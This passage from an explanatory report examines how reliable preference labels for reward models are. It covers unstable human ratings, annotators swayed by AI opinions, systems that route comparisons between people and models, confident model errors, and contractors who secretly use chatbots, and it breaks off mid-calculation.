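Some of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These cases were picked for their inconsistency, so the counts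 don't show how common either type is. The paper's estimates of how often people gave very similar exchanges conflicting scores range from 20% to 55%.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. When they filtered out the less consistent annotators, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. A developer who kept only consistent annotators would therefore also get stricter labels.

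The 18.6% figure relies on an indirect measure of consistency. Annotators hadn't rated the same request twice, so the researchers compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who firmly believes that one privacy request is harmless and another dangerous can therefore look inconsistent. An appendix compares simulated five-person panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn from only half the annotators. The verdict changed on 17 requests with the more consistent half and on 11 with the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines both counts, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of the verdicts. The verdict on a request that divides people almost evenly could change whichever half the researchers removed.

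*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons between two answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. Their choices were less consistent when they had originally called one answer only slightly better, and the researchers left those comparisons out of their later tests.

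People may not notice when someone reverses their choice. In an experiment from *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 participants picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained why on a separate page. Four times for each participant, that page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants did not report 91% of these switches. One person had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it said Lucifer was a planet. Some participants wrote reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered it without noticing the switch. The page also hid the original pair, which made the switch harder to spot.

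Unstable choices can still be informative. Someone who picks answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can capture. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is true of many constructed preferences. They worry about choices that vary because of something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers. An assistant's opinion could be another such influence. If annotators form a preference while looking at the screen, a suggestion shown there may help create the preference that the label appears to record.

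### When people see an AI's opinion of two answers

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 have tested this directly by showing people an AI's opinion while they compare two answers. Shi and colleagues did so with their pairs of chatbot replies, but they scored the results only against the original user's choice.

The clearest evidence comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which people, mostly graduate students, voted on which of two answers was better. When they disagreed with GPT-4, they saw its verdict and reasons. They considered these reasonable in 75% of these cases and wanted to change their vote in 34%. The study had no comparison group that read equally fluent arguments for the answer GPT-4 had rejected, so it can't show how many people recognised a better judgement and how many were simply persuaded.

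These revisions could only move people's votes towards GPT-4's, because the website showed GPT-4's opinion only to people who disagreed with it. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 matched people's votes 85% of the time when neither declared a tie. If people revised 34% of the votes that disagreed, agreement would rise to about 90% without any change in GPT-4's verdicts.

GPT-4 could also give a plausible reason for either choice. When the researchers showed it two answers about business etiquette in Japan in both orders, it preferred whichever came first, each time because that answer was "more detailed". In one set of tests, it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of pairs. GPT-4 is an old model, but the example shows why an annotator's agreement with a well-written explanation is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

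Research on other decisions also suggests that people can absorb an AI's opinion. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants making moral decisions followed AI advice more closely when it came with reasons, and then followed it about as closely as they followed other people. Those influenced by other people may have gone along with the group in public while privately disagreeing, since 56% of their spoken answers differed greatly from what they wrote on their own forms, compared with less than 3% for AI advice.

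The influence can also be deliberate. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers tried to make people's choices fit the assumptions of a training algorithm. They succeeded by showing participants information about how the algorithm would score the options, and also by rewording the question. The tasks were decision problems, not chatbot answers, but the same approach could make preference labels easier to learn from without making them more representative of what people want.

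Suggestions probably affect close comparisons most, and these matter a lot to a reward model. *Aligning to Illusions* reversed 30% of the labels in a training set. The smaller of two reward models changed its preference on 23% of pairs when the reversed labels were for the pairs with the clearest difference in score, and on 40% when they were for the closest pairs. An AI assistant could therefore do considerable damage even if it rarely changed labelers' minds about obvious choices.

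### Reminders and recommendations

A suggestion may also help annotators notice something they already care about. Someone who likes one answer's friendly tone might switch to the other answer after learning that the friendly one ignored half of the question. The annotator may think the new choice better reflects their own priorities, even though they wouldn't have made it alone.

An assistant can help annotators without recommending an answer. *DxHF* (2025) presents a labelling tool that breaks two answers into separate claims to make them easier to compare. As *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains, a language model extracts the claims, and the tool links related ones and emphasizes those more relevant to the user's question. Annotators can return to the full text and make the final choice themselves, but the tool still directs their attention. If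 it treats a warm opening sentence as irrelevant, for instance, annotators may give less weight to tone.

Whether a reminder improves the label also depends on what the developer wants to know. For medical advice, a choice made after checking for dangerous omissions is probably more useful than a first impression. For tone, the first impression may be better evidence, because users will read the chatbot's answer without an assistant to point out its faults.

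A developer could test for undue influence by randomly varying which answer the assistant recommends. Suppose 60% of unaided annotators prefer answer A. If 75% choose it after reading an argument for A, but only 40% do after reading an argument for B, the recommendation has a large effect. The influence may not be undue, though, because each argument might have reminded people of something they value. A stronger test would later show each group the other argument and ask them to choose again. If the two groups still differed, their choices would depend partly on which argument the assistant gave them first.

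## Sending some comparisons to people and the rest to a model

A developer can prevent AI suggestions from swaying annotators by sending each comparison to either a person or a model, so that annotators never see the AI's judgement. Google DeepMind's researchers took a similar approach when they routed uncertain fact checks to people. Two other systems route preference labels. One predicts which kinds of comparison benefit from a human label, and the other looks for labels that a model has probably got wrong. Both could produce good training data with a fraction of the usual human labels, but neither reliably catches mistakes that a model makes with confidence.

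### Predicting where a human label helps

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, published the first system in 2024. In *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), the researchers collected more than 10,000 comparisons, called MultiPref, and had them labelled both by GPT-4 and by people on Prolific. They then made versions of the dataset with human labels for some items and GPT-4's labels for the rest. They trained a reward model on each version and recorded its score on RewardBench.

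These results served to train a performance prediction model. Its inputs are counts of the human-labelled items that have certain features, such as a long prompt or two very similar answers. Its output is the RewardBench score that a reward model trained on that mix should reach. The researchers used quadratic regression, which for a single feature looks like this:

predicted score = a + bn + cn²

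Here n is the number of human-labelled items with the feature, and the regression estimates a, b and c. One more human label changes the predicted score by about b + 2cn. If b is 0.004 and c is −0.000002, the first human labels each add about 0.004 points, the 500th adds about half as much, and any after the 1,000th lower the score. An item usually has several features, so its predicted gain combines several of these effects.

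To choose a mix, the researchers simulate many ways of dividing the items between people and the model. They predict the score for each, which avoids training a reward model for every candidate, and keep the best.

A version of MultiPref with about 37% human labels did better on RewardBench than the fully human version, and Miranda reports similar patterns on three other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple comparisons may not need a person, while the most complex may be just as hard for people as for a model.

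The choice of RewardBench weakens the result. The system learned to raise RewardBench scores, and its developers measured its success by the same scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* later compared open reward models on several benchmarks and found that a rise on RewardBench from about 80 to over 90 often brought no improvement on the others. The system's developers also had to buy human labels for all of MultiPref before they could predict which ones were worth buying, so the method saves money only if its predictions hold for new data. A current model would also probably need help with different items than GPT-4 did.

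### How RLTHF finds labels to correct

The second system, from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, doesn't need human labels for a whole dataset in advance. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a loop whose name stands for "reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback":

1. A general-purpose model, GPT-4o in the main tests, labels every comparison.
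2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels.
3. For each pair, they subtract the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the chosen one, and rank the pairs by this gap.
4. A program reverses the labels with the most negative gaps, and people label the pairs that come next.
5. The researchers build a new training set from the human labels and the pairs with larger gaps, leaving out most of the doubtful ones.
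6. They train a new reward model, rank the pairs again and return to step 4.

The third step works because a reward model's scores can contradict its training labels. The model learns patterns that fit most of the labels, so an occasional labeling mistake stands out. Suppose GPT-4o usually chooses the more accurate answer but chooses the less accurate one in a particular pair. The reward model might score the chosen answer 0.5 and the other one 2, a gap of −1.5.

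The researchers decide which labels to reverse automatically by looking for a bend in the ranked curve that marks where the clear-cut pairs begin. If the bend is at a gap of +3, the program reverses every label with a gap below −3, and people start labelling from there.

The researchers ran the loop on a random quarter of each dataset and had the last reward model label the rest. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has 161,000 training comparisons about helpful and harmless answers. OpenAI's TL;DR has 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on separate test comparisons rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% when people labelled 6% of the full dataset, about 9,700 comparisons. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people labelled 7%, about 6,500 comparisons. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy only marginally.

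A few thousand human corrections can have little effect among so many model labels, so Xu and colleagues repeated each human label four times in the training data. In one test on HH-RLHF that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. It reached 75.7% without any human labels, and only 75.8% when human labels were included but not repeated and doubtful pairs were kept.

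### What the "human" standard was

Xu and colleagues describe these results as comparable to full human annotation. However, they took their human labels from the existing datasets, trained a reward model on all of them, and then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the correct answers in all the experiments and as the source of the "human" corrections.

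The 6% figure is hard to interpret because each correction came from a set that a reward model had already cleaned up using all 161,000 human labels. A developer who had paid for only 9,700 labels couldn't have cleaned the set this way.

The altered labels are probably also easier for a reward model to match than real ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers and annotators agreed on about 77% of comparisons in the project that produced the TL;DR preferences. If both were equally accurate and made independent errors, each was right about 87% of the time, and even a perfect judge would match one person's labels only that often. A reward model trained on the fully relabelled TL;DR data scored 89.6%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), which reversed labels in several preference datasets, suggests that HH-RLHF may be noisier than most, because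 reward models trained on it became uncertain sooner than most.

Xu and colleagues made the change because wrong human labels tend to fall among the same difficult pairs that RLTHF sends to people, so the errors would spread through later rounds. The researchers considered this an unfair penalty for using old datasets, whose annotators had been overworked. But real annotators would make mistakes on those pairs too, and RLTHF would repeat each mistake four times. A developer could spend some of the savings on better labels. Having five people judge each of the 9,700 comparisons would take about 30% as many labels as the full dataset contains.

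The researchers also trained chatbots directly on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each chatbot's answers with the ones the same model gave before this training. The table shows how often Claude chose the trained chatbot's answers.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
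| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Altered human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

RLTHF did best on both datasets, by a larger margin over the original labels than over the altered ones. On TL;DR, though, GPT-4o's labels, with no human labels added, came within a point of either human set, a difference that could easily be chance in a test of 4,000 prompts. The HH-RLHF result is more impressive, but it depends on the judgments of a single AI judge.

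### Mistakes the model makes with confidence

RLTHF looks for labels that don't fit the pattern of GPT-4o's other labels, so it misses consistent mistakes. If GPT-4o favours long answers, the reward model learns to reward length. The mislabelled pairs then have large positive gaps and go back into the training set as reliable. Where GPT-4o correctly chose a short answer, the gap may even be negative enough for the program to reverse the correct label.

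Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data, to see whether the model has broadly misunderstood the task. If 4% of the confident labels were wrong, people would still agree with most of this sample, so the check would not indicate a problem.

Even recent models are often confident when they are wrong. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two answers and state a probability for their choice. When GPT-6 Astra was at least 90% confident, it was wrong on 3.5% of RewardBench pairs and 2.0% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder benchmark. These mistakes made up 41% and 25% of its errors on the two benchmarks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 53% and 68%.

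The error rate among confident choices also depends on the material. JEV, a cheap judge that returns only probabilities, was wrong on 1.5% of its confident choices when the better answer was more elaborate, and on 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. In another test, three judges checked 200 general answers for false claims without a source to consult. They matched human labels 54% to 56% of the time, with an average confidence between 91% and 96%. A router that relied on confidence would have sent few of these answers to people.

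A second model is a poor check on the first because different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave other models the cases that JEV had gotten wrong with the most confidence, and 96% of those models' verdicts matched JEV's wrong answer. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

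The Allen Institute's system doesn't use confidence, so a person may see a confident mistake if the item has features that favour a human label. Confident mistakes on other items still go unseen.

### Estimating what routing misses

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and sends people the 20% on which the model is least confident. The model is wrong on 20% of those and on 3.5% of the rest, which is the rate Li and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra's confident choices on RewardBench. For now, assume that people are always right.

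| Comparisons | Number | Model's errors | Errors left after routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to people | 2,000 | 400 | 0 |
| Kept by the model | 8,000 | 280 | 280 |
| Total | 10,000 | 680 | 280 |

Routing removes most of the errors, but the 2,000 human labels give the developer no information about the 280 that remain. To estimate that number, the developer can also send people 500 comparisons drawn at random from all 10,000, regardless of confidence. About 100 of them were going to people anyway, so this costs about 400 extra labels, all on comparisons the model had kept. On average, people will find 14 errors among them:

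estimated errors missed = 8,000 × 14 / 400 = 280

The estimate is rough because the sample is small. If p is the error rate in a sample of n from a group of N, its standard error is:

√( p(1 − p) / n × (1 − n/N) )

The standard error here is about 0.9 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably between 1.7% and 5.3%, or roughly 140 to 420 wrong labels. Halving the standard error would take around 1,400 labels instead of 400.

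The developer can get a more precise estimate by dividing the comparisons into bands of similar confidence and sampling at random within each. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated such audits on exam questions with known answers. With 200 labels, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when each band was sampled in proportion to its size, and by 4.6 points when the same number was taken from every band. The model's confidence doesn't need to be accurate, because it is used only to form the bands.

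A developer can also use a random sample to set the routing threshold. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) presents a method in which the developer first decides what share of wrong labels the finished dataset may contain. The method then estimates an upper limit on the errors the model would leave in the dataset at each possible threshold. In the example, 14 errors in a sample of 500 suggest that 2.8% of the labels in the whole dataset are wrong, with a 95% upper limit of about 4.0%. A developer who accepts 5% can keep the current threshold, but one who wants no more than 3% must send more comparisons to people or take a larger sample.

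Candès and colleagues point out that this method can waste money if the model's confidence is misleading. In their extreme example, the model is confident but always wrong on one group of items, and unsure but always right on another. The method would then buy human labels for the entire second group. They suggest using a small labelled sample to correct the confidence scores separately for each group.

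These calculations all treat the human label as correct. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which describes a system for routing an online retailer's product-labelling tasks, makes the same assumption and acknowledges that reviewers can disagree. With preferences, the assumption can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose people are wrong on 10% of the 400 sampled comparisons, whether or not the model is right. They will catch about 13 of the model's 14 errors but also reject about 39 of its 386 correct labels. The developer sees 51 disagreements and estimates about 1,000 errors among the 8,000 comparisons instead of 280.

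If d is the share of disagreements and e is the human error rate, a standard correction gives the model's error rate as:

p = (d − e) / (1 − 2e)

With d at 12.8% and e at 10%, p comes out at 3.5%, which is correct. But if the developer believes e is 8%, p comes out at 5.7%, and if they believe it is 12%, p comes out at about 1.1%. A safer approach is to have several people judge each sampled comparison without seeing the model's label. If three people each make errors independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

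The errors are also worth reading. If 12 of the 14 favour the longer answer, the model is probably biased towards length, which would harm a reward model more than 280 unrelated errors would.

### What people contributed in larger pipelines

The human share of large preference datasets varies widely. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from NVIDIA, used 82,000 comparisons, about 50,000 of them from the human-labelled HelpSteer datasets. For the rest, the researchers had a weaker model write the good answer and a stronger one write a deliberately bad answer, so they knew the label in advance.

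*Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026) relied much more on AI. It added a training stage with 10,000 human comparisons, less than 1% of the number of examples in the previous stage. Its reward model's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.2%, but the new stage also changed the training method, so the human labels may not account for the whole gain.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides the most detailed evidence. Its researchers gathered 40 million existing comparisons and kept 26 million. In each of eight rounds, people labelled a small set, and the researchers looked for comparisons similar to those their reward model got wrong. Language models labelled these, guided by human-labelled examples. Reward models then filtered the remaining millions, and language models settled many of the disputed labels. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for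 about nine months, a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000, or less than 0.5% of the final dataset.

To measure the human contribution, the researchers filtered one round's data in different ways and trained a reward model on each version. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a longer test, the score was 74.5 after eight rounds without human guidance, compared with 83.0 for the full method.

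However, much of the human contribution depended on AI. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. That gain may not be real, because each group worked on different comparisons, which alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. Annotators who also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed raised the score by 1.1 points. Those who could also use search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2 points, though the rules forbade them to let the AI decide.

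The researchers also did the kind of random check that RLTHF lacks. People agreed with 86% of the labels the automatic filter had kept and 92% of its reversals. The share of kept labels they disputed, about one in seven, is four times the rate of confident errors in the example above, although some of these disputes must reflect ordinary differences of opinion.

Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those they couldn't decide. The human labels therefore offered the least guidance on matters of taste, where the language models also agreed least with people.

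## Annotators who use AI without permission

A developer that routes its hardest comparisons to people expects human judgements. If an annotator secretly pastes a comparison into a chatbot, the developer records another model's opinion as a human label. Public evidence doesn't show how often this happens in preference labelling. The best measurements come from research platforms, where people summarise texts or answer surveys, and estimates of AI use there range from under 10% of participants to over 80%. The public evidence on contractors who train commercial chatbots is limited to leaked documents, company statements and a handful of interviews.

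### Summaries written for pay in 2023

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West published an early estimate of unauthorised AI use in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 each to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. To detect machine-written summaries, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on others that the researchers generated with ChatGPT. The classifier was right on 99% of test examples. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, caught only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

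The researchers estimated that workers had used AI for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The higher figure counts the 21 of 46 summaries that the classifier rated as more likely machine-written than not, and the lower figure counts the 15 it rated at least 98% likely to be machine-written. Because there were so few summaries, the estimate is less certain than this range suggests, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

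A month later, a larger team that included the same researchers gave the task to 168 people on Prolific. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* that 33% to 35% of the summaries were AI-written, depending on how they combined the classifier's scores. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries by people who had copied text during the task, but only 9% of the others. The classifier had no information about copying, so this difference is good evidence that it was detecting AI use.

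Nobody had told these participants to avoid AI, so they weren't breaking a rule. The next experiment tested whether telling participants to avoid AI made a difference.

### Requests and obstacles

Veselovsky and colleagues randomly divided 720 people on Prolific among nine versions of the summarising task, which combined three sets of instructions with three page designs. The instructions said nothing about AI, asked for a summary "in your own words", or directly asked people not to use a language model. The page showed the abstract as ordinary text, showed it as an image, or blocked copying and pasting. The table shows the classifier's estimate of AI use in each version.

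| Request | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request not to use AI, combined with an image, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Each version had only about 80 participants, so small differences between versions mean little, but the overall reduction was statistically significant. Asking people to use their own words had no clear effect.

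The researchers also asked everyone afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT. They had nearly conclusive evidence against 31 people, who had either finished impossibly fast or pasted in leftovers from ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of these admitted using it. Another 31 of the remaining 689 participants also admitted it, so the strict test had missed most of the people who admitted using ChatGPT.

The direct request not to use AI may have reduced admitted use more than actual use. When there was no obstacle to using AI, the request lowered admitted use from 15.8% to 3.0%, but the classifier's estimate of actual use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. This pattern didn't hold when the page blocked pasting. Blocking pasting also has a drawback, because it removes one of the best signs that somebody used a chatbot.

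By one measure, the AI-written summaries were better. They kept 40.1% of the keywords that carried the essential information, compared with 31.2% for summaries that the classifier attributed to people. Of the summaries attributed to people, those from people who had been directly asked not to use AI kept fewer keywords than the others, possibly because the classifier had missed some AI-written summaries in the other groups, which would have raised those groups' scores.

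The AI-written summaries were also much more alike, with a similarity score of 45.6 compared with 27.1. This matters more to a developer who pays several annotators to judge the same pair than to someone who only needs a good summary, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake the annotators share.

### From summaries to comparisons

These figures may be a poor guide to preference labelling. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. In a comparison, most of the effort goes into reading, and recording the choice takes one click. To get a chatbot's verdict, an annotator has to paste in the user's prompt and both answers, then read the reply. This saves little effort on two short answers about a film, but a lot on two long programs.

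Many labelling projects also require annotators to write reasons, a task much closer to summarising. Chatbot text had reached commercial training projects by the time of these studies. Futurism describes internal documents from the vendor Scale AI that the magazine Inc. obtained, about a programme that trained Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents contain complaints about "spam" from the programme's supposed experts, including gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text.

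The risks of getting caught also differ, since a Mechanical Turk worker might lose a dollar and a contractor might lose a job. A developer therefore can't assume that chatbots make a third of its comparisons, or that they make fewer.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent estimates vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, with both multiple-choice and written questions. They suspected AI use if someone copied a passage of the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every written question, or admitted it. By this standard, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk had used AI. The Mechanical Turk figure probably includes other kinds of careless or dishonest work, since 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, a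 sign that some were working together or were the same person.

Another study points to a similar rate on Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 participants between May and July 2025 and looked for answers that people couldn't have typed. Despite measures to deter this, about 9% had submitted such answers and may have used AI or another outside source.

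These results don't show that AI use on Prolific has fallen from a third to a tenth since 2023, because the tasks and detection methods were different. The 2023 researchers judged the writing itself, while the 2025 researchers mostly looked for pasted text. Their keystroke checks would have missed someone who retyped a chatbot's answer from a phone.

Other figures that look comparable measure something else. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports signs of AI in up to 45% of submissions, but Xu and Malkin describe this as an upper limit because it counts people who copied or pasted text for any reason. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that about a third of online survey takers say they have used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions, which would include people who did so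 only once.

Asking people not to use AI, or making it harder to use, also had mixed results in Xu and Malkin's study. They detected no AI use among 50 people on Prolific whom they asked not to use it, but they detected only four users in a separate group of 50 who got no such request, so the difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting. At least 27.5% of participants still appeared to have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. The page recorded no keystrokes for 13.7%, which suggests that these participants had tampered with its code.

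Researchers who collect human data know about the problem. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had paid online workers for written answers, 44 had noticed AI use. One suspicious answer was enough for a researcher to be counted, so the figure doesn't show what share of workers used AI. The survey probably also attracted people who were already worried about the issue.

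The 44 researchers relied mostly on impressions. Twenty-eight had noticed an AI-like writing style and 28 had noticed unusually fast work, but only five had used automated detectors. Xu and Malkin's results cast doubt on speed as a sign of AI use. The people they suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

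When the researchers found AI-written answers, 57% excluded them and 39% rejected the workers' submissions, but 14% kept the answers without marking them. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which didn't prohibit it.

So far, few people seem to have handed the whole task to an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, writes that the company tested 5,200 participants on ten platforms and detected agents at a rate of 1% or less on every platform except Mechanical Turk. Bradley has an interest in this result, because Prolific sells access to human participants. Bradley also reports that when Prolific's researchers ran agents through the survey, the agents matched or beat the average person on nearly every measure of quality, so a customer who checked only answer quality would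 have accepted them.

### The contractors who train ChatGPT

In September 2026, a week after revealing Project Lily, the journalist Joseph Cox reported that contractors had been fired for using AI to train OpenAI's models. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents, a statement by the vendor Mercor and anonymous interviews.

According to one of the documents, a project can include more than 10,000 contractors. Another gives instructions to reviewers, whose duties include catching colleagues who use AI. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even Grammarly or a translation tool. They also may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because detectors "are not reliable". They are told to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue", and not to tell the people they suspect what raised the suspicion.

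Mercor confirmed on the record that its contracts forbid the use of language models to complete projects. It said that when it confirms an annotator has broken this rule, "we immediately remove them from the project", but it did not say how many cases it had confirmed.

All the evidence on how often this happens comes from people Cox doesn't name. Two of the three contractors who described OpenAI projects said people had been dismissed for using AI. One said they saw it "all the time" and that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. These accounts support one another and fit Mercor's statement, but they don't establish whether 1% or 30% of contractors use AI, and even a full list of dismissals would include only people who were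 caught.

The ban on detectors makes sense at this scale. Suppose 5% of 10,000 contractors use AI, and a detector flags 80% of them along with 5% of those who don't. It would flag 400 people who used AI and 475 who didn't, so if a manager dismissed everyone flagged, more than half of the dismissals would be mistaken.

Human reviewers may do better, but they make mistakes too. In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers read the answers and judged which looked AI-written. Of the participants they suspected, 80% had also admitted using AI or shown suspicious copying and pasting. Cox reports that OpenAI's reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, though an honest contractor's work can show any of these signs. Keeping the signs secret makes them harder to evade, but contractors who are wrongly accused then have more trouble defending themselves.

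### Careless, hostile and copied labels

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. Cox doesn't say that this person worked on OpenAI's models.

They were probably right that one saboteur makes little difference. Suppose 80% of honest annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The table shows how many labels would favour A if some annotators behaved differently.

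| Share behaving differently | They choose at random | They pick the answer they think is worse | They copy a chatbot that prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 74% | 72% |
| 40% | 68% | 56% | 48% |

When most annotators prefer response A to response B, people who click at random can weaken that majority but can't reverse it. Saboteurs would have to make up half the workforce to reverse it. If annotators copy a chatbot that prefers B, the majority reverses once about 38% of them do so. A chatbot that prefers B because it is longer will cause the same reversal on many other pairs.

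On pairs where the chatbot is right, annotators who copy its choices strengthen the correct majority. Secret AI use therefore isn't always worse than careless human work, but the developer can't tell which chatbot the annotators used or what its biases are. If ChatGPT's own trainers use ChatGPT, one of those biases may be a preference for its own style.

Cox links the dismissals to model collapse, in which models get worse after training on AI-written text. This concern is reasonable for the critiques and model answers that contractors write, but it applies less to preference labels, which contain no text to imitate.

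### Why a bare choice reveals so little

A choice between A and B gives almost no clue about who made it, because a chatbot and a careful person will often choose the same answer. A 100-word summary has many small clues about who wrote it.

Suppose 10% of annotators copy a chatbot and the rest work alone. On one pair the chatbot chooses A, as do 75% of the people working alone. The chance that an annotator who chose A was copying is:

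0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.75) ≈ 0.13

The choice raises the probability that the annotator used AI from 10% to only 13%. A long series of choices can reveal more, so some researchers look for statistical patterns across many labels.

An annotator's behaviour can also reveal AI use, but mostly in tasks that involve writing. Prolific says that its check for AI-written answers to open-ended questions monitors more than 15 kinds of behaviour, such as pasting and switching between browser tabs, and wrongly flags only 0.6% of honest participants. In February 2026 the company added a check that covers every type of question, but it looks for automated software. It isn't designed to detect a person who reads a chatbot's verdict on a phone and then clicks on that answer in an ordinary browser.

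Xu and Malkin had the same difficulty with their multiple-choice questions. Suspected AI users answered six of the nine opinion questions differently from other participants. For example, they were more comfortable with drones recording them in private spaces. The researchers couldn't tell whether these opinions came from a chatbot or from people clicking without reading. The suspected users also did worse on a simple reading check, with 67% correct compared with 91%, although the leading chatbots answered it correctly. Some of the suspected users had probably used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly.

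Tab switching alone was a weak sign of AI use, since it missed many suspected users and flagged many other people. The number of mouse clicks was nearly the same in both groups.

Requiring a written reason gives reviewers something to examine, but they may then catch the wrong people. An annotator who chooses carefully and asks a chatbot only to correct the explanation's grammar will look suspicious, even though the label is human. Reviewers will miss an annotator who copies the chatbot's verdict and types a clumsy sentence to justify it.

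### Pay, speed and monitoring

What annotators gain from using a chatbot depends on how they are paid. The workers on Mechanical Turk received $1 for a summary that should have taken about four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. Anyone who used ChatGPT to finish in one minute could in principle earn four times as much per hour. A contractor paid by the hour gains nothing directly by finishing early, but a chatbot may help them meet a tight time limit.

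Annotators have motives besides saving time. The contractor who admitted to Cox that they had used AI said they "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Xu and Malkin's suspected users don't seem to have finished any sooner, so they may have wanted to save mental effort. Habit also matters. In the 2023 experiment, people who often used language models in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use one for the task.

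The threat of dismissal can also deter annotators less when their work is insecure. In a feature republished by 凤凰网, a writer called Katya says she joined a Mercor project that was paused after two days and cancelled a few days later. Mercor then offered her another project on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted because the first job had ended so suddenly, and she worked until she had to sleep.

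A simple calculation shows how this affects the incentive. An annotator who thinks only about money gains from using AI if:

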